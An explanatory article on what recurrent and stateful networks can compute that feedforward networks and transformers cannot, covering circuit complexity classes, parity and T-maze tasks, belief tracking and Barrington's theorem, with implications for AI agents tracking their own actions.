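# What recurrent and stateful networks can compute that feedforward networks cannot, and what this means for AI agents

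## Feedforward, recurrent and stateful: what the words mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that many small units compute together. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are set by training, then adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. In a feedforward network, signals pass once through a fixed number of layers, with no loops. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so at each step it computes a new state from its previous state and the current input: sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). State is anything a system carries from one step to the next that can change its later outputs. A system is stateful at a given step if it carries state across that step, and stateless otherwise.

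Computer scientists and neuroscientists have long argued about what recurrence adds to a network. The question now matters in practice because companies deploy language models as agents that buy things, edit files and send messages over hours or days. These agents need an accurate record of what they have already done. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, which is feedforward within each run but sits inside a loop that feeds its output back in as input. Whether the feedforward core limits an agent's record depends on the architecture's mathematical limits, what training produces, and the software around the model.

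### One small network, with and without a loop

Take three units, each of which outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They receive two bits, x₁ and x₂:

- A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 (at least one bit is 1)
- B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 (both bits are 1)
- C outputs 1 if A − B ≥ 1 (exactly one bit is 1)

This is a feedforward network with two layers. It accepts two bits, and there is nowhere to put a third.

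If we connect C's output back to the input where x₂ used to enter, the units receive one new bit, xₜ, at each step, together with C's previous output, sₜ₋₁, which starts at 0. The weights have not changed, but the network can now process a stream of any length with three units and one bit of state. The state flips whenever a 1 arrives, like a lamp with a push button. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the state runs through 1, 1, 0, 1. The network computes parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

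If the number of steps is fixed in advance, we can remove the loop by unrolling the network. We make one copy of the three units for each step and run the wire from C into the next copy instead of back to the start. Four steps give twelve units in eight layers, and t steps give 3t units in 2t layers. Every signal now travels forward, every copy has the same weights, and on t inputs the output matches the loop's exactly. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, unrolls a recurrent network with three hidden units and notes that the feedforward version must be as deep as the number of steps the recurrent one runs. Programmers also unroll recurrent networks to train them, adjusting the copies together.

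### The argument that recurrence adds nothing

Several papers in vision science had argued that some hard visual tasks require recurrent connections like those in the brain. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, list this among the myths of their field. Since a recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into a feedforward one, they conclude that "there is no task that can only be solved with recurrence". They think much of the dispute comes from confusing computation, the mapping from inputs to outputs, with implementation, which covers memory, number of neurons, energy and flexibility. Unrolling preserves the computation, but they grant that recurrent networks have an advantage in implementation.

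In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) start from the same equivalence but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent networks, in which all the loop connections have weight zero. They call a network realistic if it fits into a skull or onto available hardware. Many realistic recurrent networks become too large to be realistic when unrolled, because unrolling makes a copy of the network for each time step. A deep feedforward network can be compressed into a recurrent one only where it repeats the same operation.

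Spoerer and colleagues built a recurrent image classifier that stops as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, so it spends less computation on easy pictures than on hard ones. They compared it with three similar feedforward networks, and it was about as accurate as each one when it used the same amount of computation on average. Recurrence let one network replace three, because changing the threshold trades speed against accuracy, but it didn't improve accuracy for a given amount of computation.

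The two papers do not disagree about any theorem. Wichmann and Geirhos are right about computation over a finite time, which may be the relevant case for a brain that has a fifth of a second to recognise a cat. Their argument is much weaker for a machine that reads text of unpredictable length.

### What unrolling does not settle

For any number of steps t fixed in advance, some feedforward network matches the recurrent one, but it does not follow that one feedforward network matches it for every t. The unrolled lamp circuit for 100 presses has no input for press 101, while the three-unit loop keeps working. Wichmann and Geirhos cover unlimited time by allowing an infinitely deep feedforward network, which they note nobody can build.

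Unrolling the network for a thousand presses takes 3,000 units and 2,000 layers. That many layers are sufficient, but the lamp needs far fewer, because a shallow network can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. Other tasks may have no such shortcut, and most of the theorems on transformers are about which tasks have one.

Unrolling also doesn't show what a network will learn in training. A network's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find the right setting. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that one successful training run proves that an architecture can do a task, while a failed run proves only that this network failed with this data and training method. Comparisons of trained networks therefore need careful controls. *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018) used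 two. Because loops add weights, it compared the recurrent networks with wider and deeper feedforward networks that had roughly as many weights. It also compared each recurrent network with trained copies that ran for the fewest steps that still used every weight, so that only the extra running time could explain a better score from the full version.

### Attention, the cache and the number of bits

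A transformer is feedforward, yet it accepts inputs of different lengths. The input is a sequence of n tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token at each layer. A longer text adds vectors to each layer but does not add layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, therefore do not count the input length among a transformer's parameters, although real products limit it to some large value, such as 256,000 tokens.

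Vectors at different positions exchange information through attention. From the vector xᵢ at position i, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each by multiplying xᵢ with a weight matrix. It then scores every position j against position i:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the keys

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For position i, the layer uses these weights to average the values vⱼ, then multiplies the result by one more matrix. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average is mostly v₁. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately and passes its output to the next layer.

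In models that generate text, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it, so adding a new token doesn't change the keys and values of earlier positions. Serving software therefore stores them in a key-value cache. To produce the next token, the model computes a query, key and value for the newest position only, compares the query with all the stored keys, and averages the stored values. The cache grows with every token, while the lamp network's state stays at one bit. The cache saves much computation but adds no information that the text lacks. If it is deleted, running the same weights over the same tokens reproduces the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences.

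Rounding matters for the theory too. Suppose all scores are equal, and the values are 1 for one kind of token and 0 for another. Attention then outputs the fraction of 1s, and a later unit can check whether it exceeds one half. Distinguishing 501 out of 1,000 from 500 out of 1,000 requires a precision of one thousandth, or about 10 bits. A million tokens require about 20. The required precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and papers in this area usually assume this "log-precision". Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a fixed number of bits, a transformer cannot keep spreading its attention evenly as the text grows, and it can compute far less. With unlimited precision, it becomes unrealistically powerful. Actual chips use a fixed number of bits, so log-precision is an idealisation, but a sensible one for lengths at which the chip's number format can still distinguish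 the relevant fractions.

### Three classes of circuits

Theorists compare networks with Boolean circuits to describe exactly what a fixed number of layers can do. A circuit consists of gates that each take bits and output one bit, connected by wires that never form a loop. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. In all three classes below, the size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, but the classes differ in their gates and depth. Most results on transformers also require uniformity, meaning that a simple program can construct the circuit for any n.

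AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. One example is checking whether a string of bits contains two 1s in a row. The circuit has an AND gate for each neighbouring pair of bits, and all of these feed into one OR gate. Its depth is two for any length of string.

TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With them, parity becomes shallow. For three bits the circuit is

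parity = MAJ( OR(x₁,x₂,x₃), NOT MAJ(x₁,x₂,x₃), AND(x₁,x₂,x₃) )

If exactly one bit is 1, the three inner results are 1, 1 and 0, and the outer gate outputs 1. If two bits are 1, the inner results are 1, 0 and 0, and the outer gate outputs 0. The same construction works for inputs of any length. The circuit has gates for "at least one", "at least two", "at least three" and so on, each of which is a majority gate with some inputs held constant. It negates every second result and takes the majority of them all. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Since this construction computes parity from majority gates, AC0 circuits cannot compute majority either, and AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

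NC1 circuits again use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of n. To find the parity of eight presses of the lamp button, a circuit computes the parity of each pair, then combines the four results into two and the two into one. This takes three rounds, and a million presses take 20. The same method works for any device with finitely many states. The circuit represents each input as a table from old state to new state, then merges neighbouring tables two at a time until one table covers the whole sequence. NC1 therefore contains every regular language, meaning every set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), nobody knows whether TC0 contains them all.

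A recurrent network with finitely many states therefore never needs its full unrolled depth of t steps, because depth proportional to log t is enough. Whether constant depth is also enough is an open question. It matters for language models because a single forward pass (one run through all the layers, which yields one next token) of a log-precision transformer computes only functions in the constant-depth class TC0. TC0 is only a rough theoretical model of a real network (Computational Complexity blog, 2025).

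### Theorems that begin with "if"

TC0 is contained in NC1, and most researchers believe that NC1 is larger, but no one has proved it. The results that follow are theorems that assume the two classes differ. Under that assumption, no log-precision transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC1 in one forward pass at every input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has even shown that TC0 differs from the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) adds that no strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three.

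Some limits don't depend on an unproven conjecture. A transformer with constant precision can compute only functions in AC0 in one pass, and parity is provably outside AC0, so such a transformer cannot track the lamp at every input length. Each limit on transformers therefore applies to a particular model of arithmetic, and is either proved outright or depends on a conjecture.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in less than exponential time. Researchers had used the conjecture in hundreds of papers to derive limits on algorithms, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. The proof assistant Lean has checked a formal version of the proof, and two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell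 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported. If the proof holds up, it would still be true that the limits in those papers follow from the hypothesis, but this would no longer be a reason to believe in them. Refuting the hypothesis, which concerns running time, would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1. A proof that they differ does not look close either. That November, another OpenAI paper turned out to contain a circuit lower bound that grows faster than the length of the input, a kind of bound specialists had sought for decades, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Separating NC1 from TC0 requires a bound that outgrows every fixed power of the length, although only against circuits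 of constant depth.

Even a shallow neural network can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, if it is large enough. Wichmann and Geirhos cite this universal approximation theorem against claims that deep networks can never solve certain tasks. But the theorem applies to a fixed number of inputs and sets no limit on the network's size. A crude lookup table with one hidden unit for each pattern of input bits needs about a million units for 20 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. The circuit results concern networks whose depth stays constant and whose size grows only polynomially as the input gets longer. Such networks may be unable to compute a function even though a large enough network exists for each input length.

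### Pass, loop and system

People often call language models stateless. Whether they are right depends on the level.

The lowest level is the single forward pass. The weights stay fixed, and the calculation moves upward through the layers. Attention at one layer reads what the layer below produced at other positions, never what a higher layer produced. As a function of the whole text, a pass is stateless, so the same text gives the same probabilities for the next token.

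The loop that generates text picks a token, appends it to the input and runs another forward pass. This loop is stateful because each token can change everything after it. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through that token, which is why intermediate steps that a model writes down can serve as state. But a loop does not always add computational power. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the whole loop remains in TC0. There are then so few possible transcripts that one shallow circuit can check them all in parallel.

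The third level is the deployed system, which is the model together with the program that calls it, its logs, its files and its tools. Suppose a company's server keeps nothing from a request after answering it. The server is then stateless between calls, even though the loop inside each call is stateful. If the customer's program saves the conversation and sends it with the next request, the deployed system is stateful, with no change to the model or the server. A theorem about one forward pass does not limit the loop or the system unless someone shows that the limit carries over. Likewise, we can't infer what happens inside a pass from the fact that the system keeps a notes file.

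### Self-tracking

Self-tracking means keeping a correct, updated record of facts about oneself, such as choices made, actions taken and budget left. Suppose a purchasing agent starts with €500, buys a printer for €180 and paper for €60, and gets €20 back on the paper. It tracks itself correctly if it then acts on a remaining budget of €280. Or suppose a document assistant swaps the names of "draft" and "final", then those of "final" and "backup". If asked where the original draft is now, it should answer "backup". If it had made the swaps in the other order, the right answer would be "final". The order of the purchasing agent's transactions doesn't affect its budget, so the two tasks may place quite different demands on a network.

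Either record can be kept at any of the three levels. The purchasing agent might add up all the receipts from scratch within one forward pass, write "€280 left" into its own text and read that line later, or query a ledger that ordinary software maintains. An agent with a good ledger can track its budget accurately even if its model is bad at addition.

None of this is a claim about consciousness. A car's odometer keeps a correct, updated record of how far the car has gone, and nobody takes this as evidence that the car is conscious. We can test an agent's self-tracking the way we test an odometer, by comparing the record with what happened.

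## Endless streams and hidden maze moves: networks with and without loops

An odometer has to stay correct however long the drive is. Requiring the same of the lamp network gives the simplest task that networks with loops can do and networks without them cannot. The network must read an endless stream of bits and report, after every bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

The lamp network needs only two states, even and odd. If its state is correct before a bit arrives, it is still correct after the network processes that bit, so it stays correct for as long as the stream lasts.

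### Why a fixed window fails

Now take a feedforward network that sees only the last k bits of the stream. Compare two streams:

- Stream A is a 1 followed by k zeros.
- Stream B is a 0 followed by k zeros.

After bit k + 1, the network's window contains k zeros in both cases, so it gives the same answer to both. The correct answer is "odd" for A and "even" for B, so the network is wrong on one of them. The proof relies only on the network's window, so it holds for any number of units and layers, any weights and unlimited precision. Unlike many limits on transformers, it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

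The network fails on many streams, not just a few awkward ones. If the bits are fair coin flips, the number of 1s before the window is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the window shows. Once the stream is longer than the window, the network is therefore right only half the time, even if the window holds a million bits.

There are two ways around the proof. One is to let the window grow with the stream, as a transformer does while the whole text still fits in its context. Memory then grows without limit, and the remaining difficulty is how much a fixed number of layers can compute from a long input. The other is to feed the network's last answer back to it with the next bit, which creates a loop that carries one bit. A language model that writes "odd" or "even" after each bit has such a loop, so the proof applies to a single forward pass over a fixed window of raw input but not to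 the loop that generates text.

### Nerve nets and finite automata

Researchers developed a theory of networks with loops before they began training them. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of simplified neurons that either fire or stay silent, like the threshold units in the lamp. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, written in 1951 and published in 1956, the logician Kleene asked which histories of input such a net can signal by firing a particular neuron. His answer was the regular events, now usually called regular languages. We can build each of them from single inputs by allowing either of two patterns, putting one pattern after another, and repeating a pattern any number of times. For example, the strings with an odd number of 1s form a regular language. Each consists of some 0s, a 1 and some more 0s, followed by any number of repetitions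 of the block "1, some 0s, 1, some 0s", where "some" may mean none.

Marvin Minsky's textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) is a standard reference for the equivalence between these nets and finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite set of states. A net of N threshold units has at most 2ᴺ firing patterns, and the next pattern depends only on the present one and the input. The net is therefore a finite automaton with at most 2ᴺ states, which proves one half of the equivalence.

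For the other half, we can build a net for any automaton by using one unit for each pair of a state q and an input symbol a. The unit fires when the automaton is in state q and receives a. It takes input from the symbol a and from every unit whose firing means the automaton has just moved into q, and its threshold is 2. Only one unit fires at each step, so the threshold is reached exactly when both the state and the symbol match. Parity has two states and two symbols, so its net needs four units.

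### Counting with fractions

A finite automaton cannot check whether a stream of any length contains equally many 0s and 1s, because the difference between the two counts can exceed its number of states. This check is possible with a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a finite control and unlimited memory that can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its units can hold fractions of unlimited precision.

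Their units apply the function σ(x), which equals 0 for x below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. One such unit can hold a counter of any size. It stores the count s as the binary fraction q = 0.11…1 with s ones, which equals 1 − 2⁻ˢ, and three simple operations are enough to use it:

- To add one, replace q with q/2 + 1/2.
- To subtract one, replace q with 2q − 1.
- To test for zero, compute σ(2q), which is 0 if the count is zero and 1 otherwise.

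A count of three is 7/8. Adding one gives 15/16, and subtracting one from three gives 3/4. Three counters and a finite control can imitate any Turing machine, a fact already known at the time. The hard part was letting the control decide when a counter changes. The obvious way is to multiply the counter by a control signal, as Jordan Pollack had done in an earlier universal network, but ordinary units only add up weighted inputs. Siegelmann and Sontag found a way to do it by addition. With a control signal c that is 0 for "leave it" and 1 for "subtract one", the update is

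new q = σ( σ(q) + σ(q + c − 1) − σ(c) )

When c = 0, the second and third terms are zero and q is unchanged. When c = 1, the sum is 2q − 1. Siegelmann and Sontag's first universal network had fewer than 100,000 units. A year later, *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced this to about 1,000 and showed that such networks can simulate Turing machines in linear time.

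The paper explicitly sets aside training and practicality, and the construction breaks down on real hardware because precision is limited. Counting to 1,000 takes 1,000 binary digits in a single unit. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the counter works up to 24. The 25th addition rounds to exactly 1, and subtracting then gives 2·1 − 1 = 1, so the counter can never decrease.

With a fixed b bits per unit, N units have at most 2ᴺᵇ states, so the network is again a finite automaton. This is true of every recurrent network running on a chip, so "recurrent networks are Turing complete" describes an idealised machine. A laptop is also a finite automaton, but the number of states rarely limits either one, since even a thousand 16-bit numbers allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states. For an endless stream, the practical advantage of the loop is that a small network can run a finite automaton indefinitely, which is enough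 to compute parity.

### Loops that lead only to themselves

Where a loop leads also matters. In 1991 Scott Fahlman proposed recurrent cascade correlation (RCC), a design intended to make recurrent networks easier to train. Each unit receives the current input, the outputs of the units below it and its own previous output, but nothing from the units above. The lamp network does not fit this design, because C feeds back into A and B.

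Threshold units under this rule cannot compute parity. To see why for a single unit, suppose it fires when ws + ux ≥ θ, where s is its previous output, x is the new bit, w and u are weights and θ is the threshold. To compute parity, it must keep its state when x = 0 and flip it when x = 1. To keep its state, it must stay off if it was off (0 < θ) and on if it was on (w ≥ θ), so w must be positive. To flip, it must turn on if it was off (u ≥ θ) and off if it was on (w + u < θ), so w must also be negative, which is a contradiction.

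More units don't help. Stefan Kremer showed in 1996 that if the input to such a network repeats with period p, the output can repeat only with a period that divides p, or divides 2p if p is odd. The input 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has period 2, but its running parity is 0, 1, 1, 0, ..., which has period 4, so the network can't compute it.

These proofs left open whether the limitation came from the wiring or from the threshold rule. Ring (1997), in *RCC Cannot Compute Certain FSA, Even with Arbitrary Transfer Functions*, settled this by letting each unit follow any rule, as long as it has only k possible output values. A single two-valued unit can then handle parity. But Ring found another automaton that no number of such units can track. Its k + 1 states form a circle, like rooms with a door between each pair of neighbours. Each input symbol corresponds to a door. If the automaton is in a room next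 to that door, it goes through, and otherwise it stays where it is.

When k = 2, the rooms are 0, 1 and 2. A unit with two values must use the same value for two of the rooms, say 0 and 1. If the door between 1 and 2 is named next, the automaton is now in 0 or 2, and the unit again has one value for both. If the door between 0 and 1 is named after that, the possibilities are 1 and 2. So each of the three pairs of rooms shares some value. There are only two values, so one of them must cover two pairs, which together include all three rooms. Once the unit reaches that value, its output gives no information about which room the automaton is in. Later inputs only rearrange the three possibilities, so the output stays uninformative. The next unit up then gets no information about the room from the one below, so the same argument applies to it, and so on up the network.

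Two such units would have four joint values, enough for three rooms, if they could read each other, so the limit comes from the wiring. Ring adds that smooth units with billions of possible values gain little in practice, because under a constant input they settle on one value or alternate between two. Decades later, researchers again gave up computational power for easier training with linear recurrences, some of which also failed at parity at first.

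### A cue at the start of a corridor

In the parity task, a network only reads its input, but an agent also acts, often while seeing only part of its surroundings. The usual model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world is in some state, the agent receives an observation that may be the same for several states, and its action leads to a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy uses only the current observation.

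Consider a maze shaped like a T. A sign at the foot points left or right with equal probability. The agent then walks through L identical corridor cells to the junction, where turning the way the sign pointed earns 1 and turning the other way earns 0. The junction looks the same in both cases, so a memoryless policy must turn left with some fixed probability p. Its expected reward is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

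whatever p is, so choosing at random is no better or worse than always turning left. A policy with one bit of state stores the direction of the sign, keeps it along the corridor and earns 1, however large L is. A policy that sees the last k observations is back at ½ once the corridor has k cells, by the same argument as for parity.

A transformer with the whole walk in its context doesn't have this problem, since it only has to look up one early observation. The T-maze tests whether a network can retain information, while parity also tests whether it can keep updating that information.

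The agent can also store the bit outside itself. If the corridor had two visibly different lanes, a memoryless agent could take the left lane after a left sign and later turn according to the lane it was in. The agent and maze together would then be stateful, even though the policy would still be stateless. A language model that reads its own notes file works much the same way.

### What it costs to have no memory

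Randomising gains nothing in the T-maze, but in other problems it helps a great deal. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, constructed a world with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A pays R and moves the agent to the other state, while B costs R and leaves it there. In the other state, the roles of A and B are reversed. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

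| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the true state | 10 |
| Always the same action, best case | −8 |
| Chooses A or B by a fair coin | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, worst case | 8 |

An agent that always plays A wins once at best, then stays in a state where A loses R at every step. An agent that chooses by coin flip breaks even on average. An agent that alternates loses at most the first step, then wins every time, but it needs a bit that flips at every step, so it is no longer memoryless. The gaps between these agents' rewards grow in proportion to R. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that confusing just two states can reduce reward by an arbitrarily large amount. They also conclude that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, yet arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the true state.

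Learning suffers as well. The same paper analyses TD(0), a standard method that estimates the value of each observation from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next observation. Suppose two different observations both lead, without reward, to the same third one. A reward of 2 always follows a step later if the agent started from the first observation, but not if it started from the second. TD(0) gives both the same value because it never connects the reward with what came before the shared observation, which is the connection an agent must learn in the T-maze.

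These are worst cases, and the paper they come from recommended memoryless policies, because estimating the hidden state took a lot of computation and usually required strong assumptions about the world, such as knowing how many states it had. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994), gave a computationally tractable method for learning random policies. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observed tasks, although Michael Littman had shown that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

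### Position tracking with missing feedback

Tracking a position in a maze can also require the kind of updating that parity does. In *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, Keiblinger (2025) trained small networks to track an agent's position in a maze on a 32 × 32 grid. Every example used the same maze, so the networks could learn where the walls were. At each step, a network received the attempted direction and the outcome, either a move or "unchanged" if a wall was in the way, and had to predict the agent's two coordinates.

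With complete feedback this is just counting, and even a model that only sums its inputs over time got every position right. Keiblinger then withheld 20% of the outcomes. If the agent tries to go up and the outcome is missing, the network must know where the agent was to tell whether a wall blocked the move. An early mistake can therefore make every later inference wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct positions when 32 or 64 outcomes were missing.

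| Model | 32 missing | 64 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over time | 37.85 | 27.17 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 61.05 | 45.71 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 63.88 | 64.53 |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 90.20 | 75.47 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 93.21 | 82.71 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 99.42 | 94.45 |

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network from 1997 whose new state is a nonlinear function of the old one. Learned gates control what it keeps. A single LSTM layer beat four transformer layers, and with longer training it reached 99.17% on the harder version.

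Keiblinger attributes the gap to depth, arguing that the hidden moves require a number of sequential steps proportional to the length of the walk, so a network with a fixed number of layers must fail beyond some critical length. That claim is too strong for this maze. The agent has at most 1,024 possible positions, so the task is a finite automaton, and depth proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough. The transformer also improved with every added layer, and the experiment stopped at four. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. The results support only the narrower claim that, at equal width and within the same training budget, the LSTM learned the update rule much better than shallow transformers did in a single pass with no written intermediate steps.

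Mamba, a widely used linear recurrence, is absent from the maze results, but Keiblinger tested it on a second task, in which a network reads a short program full of conditional forward jumps and predicts which of two endings the program reaches. On programs with up to 16 blocks, a one-layer LSTM scored 94.7% and a 16-layer Mamba 87.9%. On programs with up to eight blocks, the best transformer scored only 68.3%, although it got more than 99% of its training programs right. The transformer failed to generalise, and a lack of depth does not by itself explain why.

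*MapFormer* (2025) argues on mathematical grounds that Mamba cannot represent spatial maps because its state update is diagonal, meaning that each number in the state feeds back only into itself, much like Ring's units. To fix this, it proposes linking the numbers in small blocks.

Keiblinger is mainly concerned with software agents, whose commands often change files in ways the agent never sees. To test this, he gave four commercial models from 2025 a series of patches to a file and asked for the final version, with their reasoning set to the minimum. Accuracy fell as the number of patches rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best until he removed the unchanged lines that normally surround each patch, and then accuracy collapsed for all four. The models had been able to see parts of the current file in those lines, so they had less need to track it. Keiblinger grants that models could track the state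 in their written reasoning, and that an agent can print the file.

### When the state is only a guess

In the maze, a network that knows its position can work out every missing outcome. An agent often cannot, for instance when a program branches on a random number or on a reply from another server. It can at best keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that linear recurrences have a particular weakness here.

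Suppose an object is in place 2 or place 3, each with probability ½. At each step it moves to place 1 with probability ½ and otherwise stays where it is. After one step, the beliefs for places 1, 2 and 3 are ½, ¼ and ¼. A printed message then shows that the object is not in place 1. The correct update sets the belief for place 1 to zero and divides the other two by their sum, which restores ½ and ½.

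A linear recurrence can do the mixing and the striking out, but dividing a state by its own sum is not a linear operation. The network can postpone the division until it produces an output, but then the stored numbers shrink from ½ to ¼ to ⅛ as the cycle repeats. In 32-bit arithmetic they reach zero after about 150 cycles, and the network loses the belief. A nonlinear recurrence can avoid this by dividing at every step. A message that reveals the full state also solves the problem, because the network can then start again from that state.

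Siems and colleagues call this strong evidence but do not claim to prove impossibility. They show the decay for two natural ways of storing a belief but report no results from networks trained on the probabilistic task. They also point out that finite precision allows only finitely many beliefs, so a linear recurrence could in principle treat each one as a state of an automaton. For beliefs about the order of ten items, with each probability rounded to one of ten levels, the automaton would need about 10⁸¹ states.

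In one experiment with trained networks, however, Mamba succeeded and an LSTM failed. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) used a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and the network sees only signals that depend on it. Mamba learned to track the belief over five hidden states. Its last layer formed five clusters, one for each state, and the spread within each cluster reflected how uncertain the belief was. The LSTM's internal representation collapsed almost to a single line. The paper links this failure to its own training protocol. An LSTM can perform division, which a linear recurrence cannot, but in this experiment it did not learn a working solution.

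## Tracking swapped objects: the main limit on transformers

A network can find the parity of a stream by counting all the 1s at once, because their order doesn't matter. Counting swaps isn't enough to track shuffled cups, since the order of the swaps affects where the cups end up. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a dealer repeatedly swaps the cups in two of the five places. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, while the same swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E.

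Five cups in a row can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The symmetric group S5 consists of the 120 ways of rearranging them, together with the rule for doing one rearrangement after another. The word problem for S5 is to compute the combined effect of a sequence of these rearrangements. This problem has become the standard test case for state tracking, and the best-known limit on transformers is based on it.

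### Six swaps by hand

| Step | Places swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | A C B E D |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | A C E B D |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | A D E B C |

Cup A is back in place 1, B is in place 4, C in 5, D in 2 and E in 3.

A recurrent network can work through the table in the same way. Its state is the current order of the row, which takes 7 bits to store, and at each step it looks up the next order. With 120 orders and 10 possible swaps, the lookup table has 1,200 entries. The construction for finite automata uses one threshold unit for each pair of a state and an input symbol, so it needs 1,200 units. If only cup A matters, five states and 50 units are enough. Both networks stay correct however many swaps the dealer makes.

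Unrolling this network would add layers for every swap. Whether a fixed number of layers could be enough depends on how hard the cup problem is for circuits.

### How five cups can compute AND

In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve. His proof converts every such circuit into instructions for moving the cups.

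The cups represent a bit as follows. If the bit is 0, every cup ends in the place where it started. If it is 1, the cups have moved around a five-cycle, a loop that passes through all five places. Two such loops are

- α: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1
- β: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

where 1 → 2 means that the cup in place 1 moves to place 2. To compute x AND y, the dealer follows four instructions:

1. If x is 1, do α.
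2. If y is 1, do β.
3. If x is 1, undo α.
4. If y is 1, undo β.

If both bits are 0, nothing moves. If only x is 1, the dealer does α and then undoes it, and the same happens with β if only y is 1. If both are 1, the four moves don't cancel, because their order matters. The cup that starts in place 1 goes to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3. Together, the four moves send the five cups around the loop 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. Mathematicians call this combination of moves a commutator. The cups end up in new places if and only if x AND y is 1, so the first cup's final place is enough to tell the answer.

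The result is another five-cycle, so the dealer can use it in another gate. The dealer carries out the four-step program in place of "if x is 1, do α". To undo the program, the dealer runs it backwards and reverses each move. Computing x AND y AND z this way takes 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 steps. The next gate may need a different five-cycle, but the dealer can convert any five-cycle into any other by rearranging the cups beforehand and reversing that rearrangement afterwards. These extra moves merge with the first and last steps, so they don't make the program longer.

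A NOT gate also needs no extra resources. The dealer adds the reverse of the loop at the end, which returns the cups to their places if they had moved and moves them if they had not. An OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates.

Each level of gates multiplies the length by at most four, so *A Note on Barrington's Theorem* states that a circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of at most 4ᵈ rearrangements. For depth 10 this is about a million. If the depth is c · log₂ n, the length is at most n²ᶜ, a fixed power of n. Any problem in NC1 therefore translates into a cup problem of at most this length, in which each rearrangement depends on one input bit. The cup problem is itself in NC1, like every task that a finite automaton can do, so it is called complete for NC1. If TC0 circuits could track the cups, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

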